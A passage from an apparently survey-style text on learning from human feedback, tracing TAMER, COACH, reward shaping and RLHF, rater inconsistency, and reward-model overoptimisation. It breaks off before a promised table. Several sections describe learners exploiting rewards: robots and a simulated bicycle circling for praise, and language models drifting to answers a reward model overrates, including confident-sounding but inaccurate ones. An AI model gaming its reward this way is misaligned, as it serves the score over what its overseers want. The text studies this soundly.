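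An ordinary reinforcement learner has to work out which of its many past actions led to a reward. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive person has already worked this out. Someone who sees a Tetris piece land in a bad place can foresee the trouble it will cause and punish the move at once. The reward then works like a label on the latest action, so the program can use simpler methods for learning from labels. It doesn't need to add up later rewards, so its discount factor is 0.

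People take time to react, so a key press may refer to an action that is already over. TAMER divides the credit among recent actions according to how likely it is that the person meant each one. In one task, actions lasted about 0.15 seconds, and the program assumed that all delays from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If a press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit because it began too recently. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

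When the person presses nothing, TAMER leaves its model unchanged, since the person may be distracted or satisfied. So it does no harm if a teacher falls silent, as Cobot's most active users did. TAMER also doesn't need to try actions at random, because the teacher punishes a bad action until the model predicts a higher reward for another one. But the program may never try a better action if the teacher doesn't know it exists.

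Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. By the third game their programs cleared an average of about 66 lines, while the four other learning programs in Knox and Stone's comparison cleared five or fewer. Some of those programs eventually did far better, and one cleared more than 500,000 lines a game after 3,000 games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve their programs further.

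Another 19 people taught TAMER the "mountain car" task, in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to reach the top of one. For the first five attempts, TAMER did better on average than a standard reinforcement learner that the researchers had tuned for good results over 20 attempts. After that, the two were about equal. The four people without a computer science background trained the car at least as well as the others.

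### Praise that pays for going in circles

Knox and Stone later noticed that everyone who had built a learner for human reward had made it short-sighted. Cobot's discount factor was 0.7, which its designers disclosed only when Knox and Stone asked. Researchers who write the reward rule themselves rarely go below 0.9. A controller for an artificial limb, also trained with human reward, used 0.99, but it took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only 13% of its value.

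A short-sighted learner doesn't account for the later effects of its actions, so the teacher has more work to do, judging each one. A far-sighted learner could in principle learn from a single reward at the goal. It could then find its own route, perhaps a better one than the teacher knew, and find another if something blocked the first.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) proposes that far-sighted learners fail because people praise so much. The researchers added up the rewards from 46 people in earlier TAMER experiments. Forty-five had given more positive than negative reward, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose programs couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more praise than punishment. The robot in Sophie's Kitchen might have deserved most of its praise, but these eight programs are less likely to have deserved theirs.

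Suppose a robot has to walk 19 steps to a goal, and its teacher gives a reward of 1 for each correct step and no reward for steps in the wrong direction. The robot can then alternate between stepping forward and stepping back, earning an average of 0.5 per step indefinitely. Knox and Stone call such a loop a **positive circuit**. Walking straight to the goal earns twice as much per step, but the rewards stop when the robot arrives.

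If the loop gives a reward of 0.5 at every step forever, its total value is 0.5/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The path to the goal has a total value of (1 − γ¹⁹)/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor | Value of the loop | Value of walking to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 8.6 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 17 |
| 1 | unlimited | 19 |

The loop becomes the better choice at a discount factor of about 0.964. The teacher could try to compensate with a bonus for reaching the goal, but at 0.99 the bonus would have to equal about 39 ordinary rewards. At 1, no bonus is large enough, because the robot can always earn more by going round the loop enough times.

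A robot that circles in this way is exploiting its teacher's habit of rewarding progress without punishing retreat.

### Testing the argument

To see whether this happens with real people's rewards, Knox and Stone froze the reward models that TAMER had learned from the 19 mountain-car trainers. A different program then learned to drive the car from each model, using discount factors from 0 to 1. It made 4,000 attempts with each setting, each limited to 400 steps, and the researchers measured its performance over the last 500.

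At a discount factor of 1, the car never reached the top in time with any of the 19 models, which was the worst possible result. At 0.99, the same happened with 18 of them. Yet with every model, the car collected more predicted reward at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. The researchers watched five of the cars that had learned at 1, and each was repeating a loop. Many cars drove well at first and then quickly got worse, presumably once they had found a loop that earned reward.

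Knox and Stone pointed out a weakness in the experiment. The 19 people had trained a learner that maximized only the next reward, and they had probably adapted to it. People training a learner that also counted later rewards might have rewarded it differently.

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which 42 people recruited online each trained a simulated robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The robot had to get through a maze of 30 squares, and the shortest route took 19 steps. As in TAMER, the program learned to predict the person's reward. But it also recalculated the long-term value of every square about 40 times per step, so it responded to new feedback almost immediately. Training ended when the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

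Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Significantly more robots reached the goal all five times with a discount factor of 0 than with 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily be due to chance. At the end of training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit.

Within each group, the robots that never reached the goal had all received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any robot that reached it. We would normally expect people to punish a failing robot more, so this suggests that praise contributed to the failures. Some trainers noticed the problem, including one whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9, who reported that it hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. Every trainer in the group with a discount factor of 0 gave mostly positive reward, but at 0.99 and 1 most gave more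 negative reward than positive.

Negative reward can solve the problem in this maze. If every step is punished, the robot should reach the goal as fast as it can to stop the punishment. But this works only if reaching the goal is the only way to end the task. If falling into a nearby pit also ends it, the robot may learn to jump in when that stops the punishment sooner.

Knox and Stone warned that different keys, instructions or learning programs might have produced different results, and that it was too early to conclude that a discount factor of 0 is always best. Their argument applies only to tasks that end when the learner reaches a goal.

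### A goal that leads back to the start

A robot that is praised at every step stops receiving reward when it reaches the goal, so Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, sent it back to the start each time and had it treat all the rewards as one endless series. In the earlier example, walking to the goal repeatedly gives a reward of 1 per step forever. At a discount factor of 0.99, the total is 100, compared with 50 for the loop.

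In theory, the change also makes a teacher's tendency to reward generously harmless. If a teacher adds 1 to every reward in a task that ends, a longer route earns more of these extra rewards than a shorter one. In an endless task, every course of action earns them at every step, so the best choice stays the same.

The researchers repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 people. Robots with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 now had similar success rates, and those at 0.99 most often reached the goal all five times. Knox and Stone describe this as the first time people had consistently succeeded in training a far-sighted learner by reward alone.

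The far-sighted robots also learned more than a single route to the goal. Once training was over, the researchers placed the successful robots on ten squares away from the shortest path. Eighteen of the 19 trained with a discount factor of 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. When the researchers then blocked the usual path near the goal, nine of those 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at a discount factor of 0.9 and none at 0 or 0.7. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because some of the robots may have visited the relevant squares more often during training.

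The remedy depended on recalculating the value of every square, which is impractical in a task with millions of situations. A more realistic program concentrates on situations it can reach soon. When Knox and Stone tested such a program on the endless maze, the typical robot took 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 under the original program.

They suspected that praise was again the cause. The robot started with a value of zero for every square, and praise raised the values of squares near those the robot had visited. Unexplored squares then looked worse, so the robot stayed where it was. It had to reach the goal to learn that it was worth reaching. The researchers suggested that starting with higher values might help, but a robot that explored everything would spend much of its time ignoring the teacher.

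Another version of the maze had a pit closer to the start than the goal was. When the task ended at either the pit or the goal, the program that recalculated everything did worse than the one that looked only nearby. Knox and Stone suggested that the first program, being the better planner, was better at finding positive circuits. Researchers later found a similar problem in language models that optimise a reward model too hard.

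They recommended that practical systems either ignore later rewards or treat the task as endless, and thought ignoring later rewards was safer until someone solved the exploration problem.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

A learner can circle for reward without any human teacher. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, taught a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. To help it learn sooner, they wrote a rule that rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. According to a passage from their paper that Klassen (2016) quotes in lecture slides, the bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap, it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away.

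The designers wanted the bicycle to reach the goal, and the extra reward was only a hint about how to get there. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to give such hints without changing which policy is best. The designer first gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. When the learner moves from *s* to a new situation *s′*, it receives the extra reward

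F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of its ordinary reward.

Potential works like height on a hill. Suppose there is no discounting, each step has a reward of −1, and the potential is minus three times the distance to the goal. The learner gains a bonus of 3 for a step towards the goal and loses 3 for a step away. If it goes forward and back, the gain and loss cancel, and its total reward is −2, as it would be without the bonus. If the designer gave 3 for each forward step and ignored backward steps, the same loop would earn 1, and the learner could repeat it forever.

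With discounting, the bonuses still cancel. Over *n* steps they add up to

γⁿ × Φ(last situation) − Φ(first situation)

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential of the goal is zero, a learner that gets there receives a total bonus of −Φ(first situation), whichever route it took. A learner that circles forever receives the same total when γ is below 1, because γⁿ shrinks towards zero. The bonus therefore can't make circling more attractive than reaching the goal.

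*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, if the designer knows nothing else about the task, this is the only form of bonus guaranteed not to change which policy is best.

A person with a reward key is unlikely to follow the formula, because they would have to take back exactly as much for each retreat as they had given for the matching advance, adjusted for discounting. The formula also requires a separate reward that already defines the real goal, and TAMER has only the person's key presses. So Ng and colleagues' result explains why ordinary praise creates loops, but it doesn't give the designer a way to remove them.

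### Reward as a comment

Perhaps the teachers in these experiments were judging the learner's actions rather than offering rewards for it to collect. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that people use praise and punishment mainly to comment on whether an action is a good idea. They give the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. If the student wrote that way only to earn praise, the habit should disappear when the mentor stops reading the work. But we expect the student to have learned something about good writing.

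On this view, the robot in the maze misunderstood its teacher. Praise for a step forward meant "that was right", and hearing it twice adds nothing except confidence. A learner that interprets feedback this way asks which behaviour the teacher probably has in mind. It starts with several candidates and updates the probability of each one:

P(target behaviour | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target behaviour) × P(target behaviour)

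The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If a teacher praises correct actions 90% of the time and incorrect ones 10% of the time, praising an action once multiplies the odds of a behaviour that includes it, relative to one that rules it out, by nine. The learner then follows the most probable behaviour, so it gains nothing by circling to hear more praise.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested which kind of learner people seem to have in mind. They showed 39 people a garden of nine squares, where dogs had to learn to follow a path to a house without trampling the flowerbeds. Each of 24 dogs made a single move, and the person responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

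The researchers then checked whether a dog could earn a net reward by walking in a loop. For loops that included punishment, they relied on each person's opinion of what a dog would accept. For example, 32 people thought a dog would prefer being scolded twice and then praised three times to getting no feedback. By this test, 36 of the 39 people had created at least one positive circuit. In one, the dog went most of the way along the path and returned through the flowerbeds. On a scale where treats counted as 1 and a shock as −1, the dog earned an average of 1.2 per lap.

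These people did not praise more than they punished. Their average response across all moves was −0.03, almost exactly neutral. Praising more than punishing overall makes positive circuits more likely, but a teacher can still create a positive circuit without doing so if the rewards for good moves outweigh the penalties for the moves that lead back to them.

The type of feedback didn't seem to matter either. In a follow-up with 80 people, half could use only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, and half could use only words. Positive circuits appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

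These results are good evidence that people don't design their feedback for a learner that maximises it, but weaker evidence that they mean it as a comment. Someone might offer biscuits as an incentive and fail to foresee that a dog could go back for more, especially after seeing each dog make only one move. About 16 of the 39 people also rewarded any move onto the path, even in the wrong direction. A dog could learn from this where it may walk, but not which way to go.

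An earlier experiment by the same group helps to separate these explanations, because people could watch virtual dogs exploit the rewards they gave. Some of the dogs maximised reward and went back along the path to collect more. Ho and colleagues report that people kept giving rewards that made this worthwhile. A lack of foresight can't fully explain that, although some people may not have understood why the dogs were turning back.

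TAMER's short-sightedness is reasonable if human reward is a comment on the action. The teacher has already considered the action's future effects when judging it, so a learner that also adds up future rewards counts those effects twice.

### Praise for doing better than before

TAMER still assumes that an action deserves roughly the same reward whenever the learner takes it. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that this was wrong, because teachers would raise their standards as the learner improved, but they hadn't tested it. TAMER could partly adjust by continuing to update its model.

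MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested the assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They found that whether people gave positive or negative feedback for an action depended on how the learner had been behaving. People judged the same behaviour more favourably from a learner that had been improving than from one that had been getting worse. This pattern is systematic, but it looks like teacher inconsistency in a record of only actions and rewards.

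The researchers proposed that human feedback resembles an **advantage**, the reinforcement-learning term for the value of an action minus the average value of what the learner currently does in that situation. Suppose turning left at a fork is worth 10 and turning right 6. The table shows how the advantage of each turn changes as the learner improves.

| How often the learner turns left | Average value | Advantage of left | Advantage of right |
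|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | +2 | −2 |
| 90% | 9.6 | +0.4 | −3.6 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | −4 |

Teachers praise the correct turn less as the learner masters it, even though their goal hasn't changed. This could also help explain why Cobot's users M and S responded less often over the months.

The researchers built this idea into a method called COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". COACH makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, without predicting a fixed reward for each action. It changes nothing when there is no feedback, so a satisfied teacher can stop. The researchers proved that COACH settles on a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback really is an advantage. They also used it to teach several behaviours to a physical robot.

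Advantages are also closely related to Ng and colleagues' formula. If V(*s*) is the value of carrying on from situation *s* with the current policy, the advantage of an action that leads to *s′* is

reward + γ × V(s′) − V(s)

This is the ordinary reward plus a bonus of the safe form, with V as the potential. If teachers gave feedback exactly this way, and V stayed fixed while the learner planned, even a far-sighted learner would have no reason to circle. V does change as the policy changes, but once a learner had settled into a loop, its usual steps would earn nothing.

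Real teachers don't follow the rule that closely. People training the backtracking dogs kept rewarding steps the dogs were only repeating. In Knox and Stone's first maze experiment, 13 of the 42 trainers gave more punishment than praise, often after trying to train a far-sighted robot. Six of those 13 still left a positive circuit in the robot's reward model.

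## Inconsistent and mistaken raters in RLHF

In 2017, the year MacGlashan and colleagues published COACH, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used human feedback to train deep neural networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they showed people pairs of clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. A reward model learned from the answers while the program trained against it. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips. Ouyang and colleagues later applied this method to GPT-3.

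### What the founding papers cite

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed "the same basic approach" as two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues in France. The earlier paper, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), considered swarms of robots. An expert can hardly write a reward rule for a swarm or demonstrate what it should do, but can often rank its attempts. Akrour's users compared whole attempts, and the program scored each attempt with a weighted sum of hand-written features. Christiano and colleagues switched to short clips and neural networks, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

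They also cited TAMER and COACH. They noted that TAMER had also learned a reward model, but for much simpler tasks. COACH learned only while a person was giving feedback, which is impractical for a game that takes thousands of hours to learn. They did not cite Cobot, Samuel, Tesauro, or Dawid and Skene.

Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues traced RLHF back no further than Christiano's paper. They didn't cite TAMER, Cobot, Akrour's work, or even Bradley and Terry, whose formula their reward model uses.

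Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention Cobot and TAMER, but date the modern form of RLHF to 2011, when Akrour's group and another group independently proposed reinforcement learning from preferences. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the ideas through economics and control theory. They worry about assumptions that came with the borrowed methods. A control engineer can assume that the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward, but people's preferences change over time.

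Each older finding about human teachers can therefore get one of three verdicts:

- **Inherited by citation:** RLHF researchers use the finding and cite earlier work that contains it.
- **Found again without citation:** they report the same thing without citing the people who found it first.
- **Left unused:** the standard procedure takes no account of it.

"The standard procedure" here means the procedure Christiano, Ouyang and their colleagues used. Their references are an imperfect record of what they knew, because researchers also learn from talks, textbooks and each other.

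RLHF papers cite earlier work for the idea of learning a reward model from a person's feedback. Christiano and colleagues took the method of using comparisons from Akrour and others, but they present as their own the observation that people find it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Tesauro had stopped scoring backgammon moves in 1989 for a similar reason, so they rediscovered this finding without citing his work for it.

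RLHF researchers also rediscovered the lesson of DAgger, that a teacher has to respond to the situations the learner gets into. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the program learns.

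### A program that expected mistakes

*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014), the second of Akrour's papers, dealt directly with unreliable users. Its program showed the user one attempt at a time, and the user said whether it was better than the best one so far. The program modelled the value the user placed on an attempt as a weighted sum of the attempt's features, and calculated how probable different weights were, given all the user's answers.

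Suppose the new attempt is really worth *z* more to the user than the old one. In Akrour's model, the user always answers correctly if the difference is larger than some threshold δ. If it is smaller,

P(user prefers the new attempt) = (δ + z) / (2δ)

With a threshold of 1, a user prefers the better of two attempts 75% of the time if it is better by 0.5, and every time if it is better by 2. A less competent user has a higher threshold.

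The threshold is unknown, so the program considers every value from 0 to a maximum, separately for each answer. Akrour and colleagues rejected a single fixed threshold because one unusually large mistake could then stop the program from finding the right weights, much as one wrong label removes the right hypothesis from a version space. Separate thresholds also allow for a user who changes their mind or hands over to someone else.

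The researchers pointed out that the model can't distinguish a competent user from one who consistently makes the same mistake, so it learns the mistake as a preference.

They tested the program on a grid of 25 squares with simulated users, whose maximum threshold they could set. The results depended mainly on the users' actual competence, but users also made more mistakes when the program underestimated it. A program that expects many mistakes learns less from each answer, so its next attempts are worse and harder to tell apart, and the user gets more comparisons wrong. Real users may also give wrong answers because they lose interest, as Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had noted in *Interactive Robot Education*.

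Christiano and colleagues cited *Programming by Feedback* but did not use this finding. They trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. Even with simulated raters, this sometimes worked worse than choosing pairs at random. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports a further problem with real people, which is that such clips often look identical to them. Lang and Baum had the same problem 30 years earlier with their blurred digits.

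Christiano's raters could say they were unable to compare two clips, and the researchers then discarded the pair. In 1997, Angluin and colleagues had recommended letting teachers say "I don't know", another idea that Christiano's team found again without citing the earlier work.

### Careless raters or different tastes

The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed on 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues considered these rates quite high.

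It is hard to tell from agreement rates whether raters disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different preferences. Suppose every comparison has one right answer, and each rater independently finds it 84% of the time. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, of cases. If instead nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of people prefer one kind of answer and 16% prefer the other, two people chosen at random also agree about 73% of the time.

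Asking raters the same question twice would separate these cases. Careless raters would agree with themselves only 73% of the time, while raters with firm but different tastes would always do so. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) includes a similar test, although its raters judged how similar two answers were, not which was better. They saw some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for similarity in form, and 19 for similarity in meaning.

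Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of these changes. When the two answers were identical, the raters gave the top score of 5 in 46 of 48 cases and never scored below 4. The sample is small, but the figures are close to those for Kulesza's experts, who gave 82% of web pages the same label twice.

Ouyang and colleagues could not have run either test on most of their training data because, to save money, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each. The standard procedure therefore uses neither Kulesza's older work on concept evolution nor Dawid and Skene's method for estimating each person's error rate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does recommend calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch raters whose labels change over time.

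Kaufmann and colleagues describe a way to include reliability in the Bradley-Terry formula. Each rater gets a coefficient β, which multiplies the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (r(B) − r(A))))

If A scores one point more than B, a rater with a β of 3 chooses A 95% of the time, one with a β of 1 does so 73% of the time, and one with a β of 0 is guessing. The formula assumes that all raters want the same thing, so a rater with unusual tastes can look unreliable. β is also hard to estimate in practice. One study estimated it by asking questions whose right answers the researchers already knew, but most tasks have no such questions.

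Agreement rates also vary a great deal with the task and how researchers measure them. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts only 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one person called a tie and the other did not. Forcing the raters to choose would have turned many of these ties into apparent preferences.

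Nine raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gave scores with an average correlation of 0.967, where 1 is perfect. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people rated interpretations of what someone had said. A single rating had a reliability of only about 0.5, but averaging several people's ratings raised it to an acceptable level.

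Averaging raters' choices helps if they differ at random, but it can hide differences in taste. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulated 60 raters in three equal groups, which preferred concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. Raters followed their group's taste 80% to 85% of the time. Suppose they compare a concise answer with a detailed one. The first group chooses the concise answer 85% of the time and the second group 15%. If the third group splits evenly, the concise answer is chosen 50% of the time overall. A reward model trained on the pooled choices gives both answers the same score, as it would if no rater had a preference.

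*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes predicting both an answer's average score and how much people's scores for it vary. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because doubling every average and every spread leaves the probability that people prefer one answer to another unchanged. The method therefore adds two reference points, called anchors. It did better than the alternatives on four datasets in which people's preferences diverge.

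Cobot had dealt with users' different tastes by learning a separate policy for each user. Ouyang and colleagues recognised the same problem, though they did not mention Cobot. They suggested that future models could adapt to the preferences of particular groups, but their own reward model pooled all raters' answers.

Even a careful, typical rater may give an answer that means little. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a range from stable preferences, through preferences formed while answering, to answers that reflect no preference. These all look the same in the data. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that people may disagree because a question is ambiguous or because they hold different values, and more careful raters would not remove either kind of disagreement.

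Replacing the raters with AI models, which many developers now use as judges, would not make the ratings consistent either. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran several of these models three times on the same questions. On one benchmark, even the most reliable model gave the same judgement all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

### Raters who can't check the answer

Raters can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues write that human feedback favours qualities that are easy to judge. They cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues, in which people rating language models' answers preferred assertiveness to factual accuracy. Raters can tell how confident an answer sounds just by reading it, but they need outside help to find out whether it is true. In an earlier robotics experiment, a program learned behaviour that looked right only from the camera angle the raters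 saw.

Ouyang's contractors faced similar limits. The researchers told them to skip questions that needed expertise they lacked, but some used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they didn't speak. The contractors also had to guess what the user had wanted, since they didn't know why the user had made the request.

Instructions can cause systematic errors too. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and suspected that the contractors rewarded needless hedging as a result. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. If this explanation is right, a second rater would not have caught the error, because they would have had the same instructions.

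Kearns and Li had proved that errors concentrated in the wrong place can make any learner fail, and Tesauro's backgammon program had revealed a mistake that nearly all experts shared for 30 years. RLHF researchers later found independently that raters share blind spots, and here too they did not cite the earlier work.

### Allowing for wrong labels

Christiano and colleagues did allow for random mistakes. In the Bradley-Terry formula, people make fewer mistakes as the gap between two clips grows. If A scores five points more than B, the chance that someone chooses B is only 0.7%. But a person can press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. The researchers therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time:

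P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))) + 0.05

The chance of choosing the worse clip now never falls below 5%.

This limits the damage from a single wrong label. When a label contradicts a five-point gap between two scores, training still moves the scores closer together, but only about a tenth as strongly as under the old formula, because a slip by the rater already explains the label well.

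The method assumes that mistakes are equally common for every rater and every pair, and that they favour neither side. A preference for confident answers breaks the last assumption, and the reward model still learns that preference. In Akrour's model, users never get an easy comparison wrong, which is nearly the opposite assumption about random mistakes. But both allow for mistakes, and Christiano cites Akrour, so the general idea was inherited. Ouyang and colleagues then went back to the plain formula.

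*Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) tested a program with simulated teachers, who told it whether each action was right but made random mistakes. The program learned both of its tasks completely when the teacher was wrong less than half the time and failed otherwise, as Angluin and Laird's analysis would predict.

Programs that use deep networks seem to be more fragile. *RIME* (2024) tested PEBBLE, an established method of learning from comparisons, on a simulated walking robot. PEBBLE's average score fell from 749 with 10% wrong labels to 490 with 20% and 230 with 30%. Angluin and Laird's formula implies that less than twice as many examples should make up for an increase from 10% to 20%, but doubling the number of labels helped PEBBLE only slightly, possibly because PEBBLE collects its experience while following a faulty reward model, so early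 mistakes also affect the experience it collects later. RIME, a method designed for noisy labels, usually scored higher than PEBBLE while using half as much feedback.

Tests like these mostly use simulated teachers with simple faults. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts B-Pref, a widely used set whose teachers choose partly at random, make occasional slips, skip questions, call close pairs equal, or pay too much attention to the end of a clip. Only the last is a systematic error. A method can pass all five tests and still train a model to sound confident because raters prefer confident answers.

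### Preferences about decisions

Even when people answer carefully and consistently, a reward model can also go wrong if it is trained on a mistaken assumption about how they choose. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people add up the reward in each clip and tend to choose the clip with the larger total, known as the **partial return**. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, who had developed TAMER, and his colleagues proposed that people judge how good the decisions in a clip are. In their model, people tend to choose the clip with less **regret**, which is how much reward its decisions lose compared with the best possible ones.

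Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, use a game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for every coin and gets 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal, and two clips each show its next three moves:

| | Towards the goal, no coins | Away from the goal, two coins |
|---|---|---|
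| Points in the clip (partial return) | −3 | −1 |
| Best possible points afterwards | 43 | 37 |
| Total | 40 | 36 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 12% of people will choose the first clip if they judge by partial return, and 98% if they judge by regret. Knox and colleagues found that regret described people's choices better than partial return did.

Regret is closely related to the advantage in COACH, but it compares each action with the best one rather than with the learner's current behaviour. Christiano and colleagues cited COACH but still added up rewards, so nobody used this finding until Knox's group did.

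*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* may therefore have taught its programs something other than a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), also by Knox and colleagues, shows that if people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return, the "reward model" learns each action's advantage relative to the best one, which is zero for the best action and negative for every other. A program that takes the highest-scoring action at each step will behave perfectly, because the scores already take the future into account.

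A far-sighted program is at greater risk. When two clips are equally long, adding three points to every step doesn't change the difference between their totals or the choice a rater is predicted to make, so comparisons can't rule out the extra points. But in a task that ends at a goal, those points can make it worthwhile to go round in circles, as praise did for Knox and Stone's robots. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by turning each game into a single endless episode. Knox and Stone had recommended the same change, but Christiano's group made it because the end of a game can reveal the goal.

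The distinction between regret and reward currently makes no difference for most language models, where the whole answer counts as one action. Both answers in a comparison are measured against the same best possible answer to the prompt, so their regrets differ by the same amount as their rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the distinction to matter more when people compare longer tasks with many steps.

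### Training people to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to answer the way the formula assumes, rather than changing the formula to suit people. They taught participants the rules of the vehicle game and encouraged different groups to judge by partial return or by regret. In the first experiment, they displayed the relevant number next to each clip without telling anyone to use it. In the second, they taught people to calculate it. They also tried changing only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

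| What the researchers did | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, tested it in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed the question | 9 | Yes, but small | Could be chance |

In seven of these eight cases, the program also learned a better reward function from the trained group's answers than from an untrained group's, judging by graphs of how often it behaved almost perfectly. The results got worse only with the group that learned to calculate partial return. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the right reward from partial returns.

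Training in regret probably failed to carry over to the new game because it was tiring. People in that group reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less to gain, because untrained people already judged largely by regret. Even after training in partial return, people followed it less closely than untrained people followed regret. This suggests that it is easier to choose a formula that matches how people already judge than to train them to use a different one.

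Changing the question is easy, but it can have unexpected effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked one group which path they would prefer to start with, hoping to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up. The answers instead shifted significantly towards regret. The experiments were small, and participants knew exactly how many points each event was worth, while people comparing two essays rarely have such exact values.

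Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this a novel research direction. It is new for RLHF, but Maulsby and Witten tried something similar in 1989 with Metamouse, which prompted users to follow the conventions its learning method relied on. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' review of related work covers neither Metamouse nor VanLehn's felicity conditions, so RLHF researchers also rediscovered the idea of training teachers to suit the learner without citing the earlier work.

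## Language models that learn what raters like

However well researchers prepare their raters, a reward model will score some bad answers too highly, and the last step of RLHF tends to push the language model toward those answers. If this training goes on long enough, the answers can get worse while their scores keep rising, which researchers call **reward model overoptimisation**. Some of the scoring mistakes occur because the reward model is small or was trained on too few comparisons. Others come from the raters' habits, which a better reward model learns more accurately.

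### A score that keeps rising

Measuring overoptimisation requires trusted judgements of the answers at every stage of training, which would be expensive to collect from people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. This "gold" model judged 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these judgements and optimised a language model against each one, so they could compare the learned score with the gold score at any point.

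They optimised with reinforcement learning and with **best-of-n sampling**, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the learned score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

Simple formulas fitted the gold score. Let *d* be the square root of the model's drift from its starting point, the same drift that the penalty in RLHF limits. Then the gain in the gold score is

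best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how quickly the reward model's mistakes eat into the improvement. For best-of-n sampling, the drift is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table shows the gain when α is 1, with two invented values of β:

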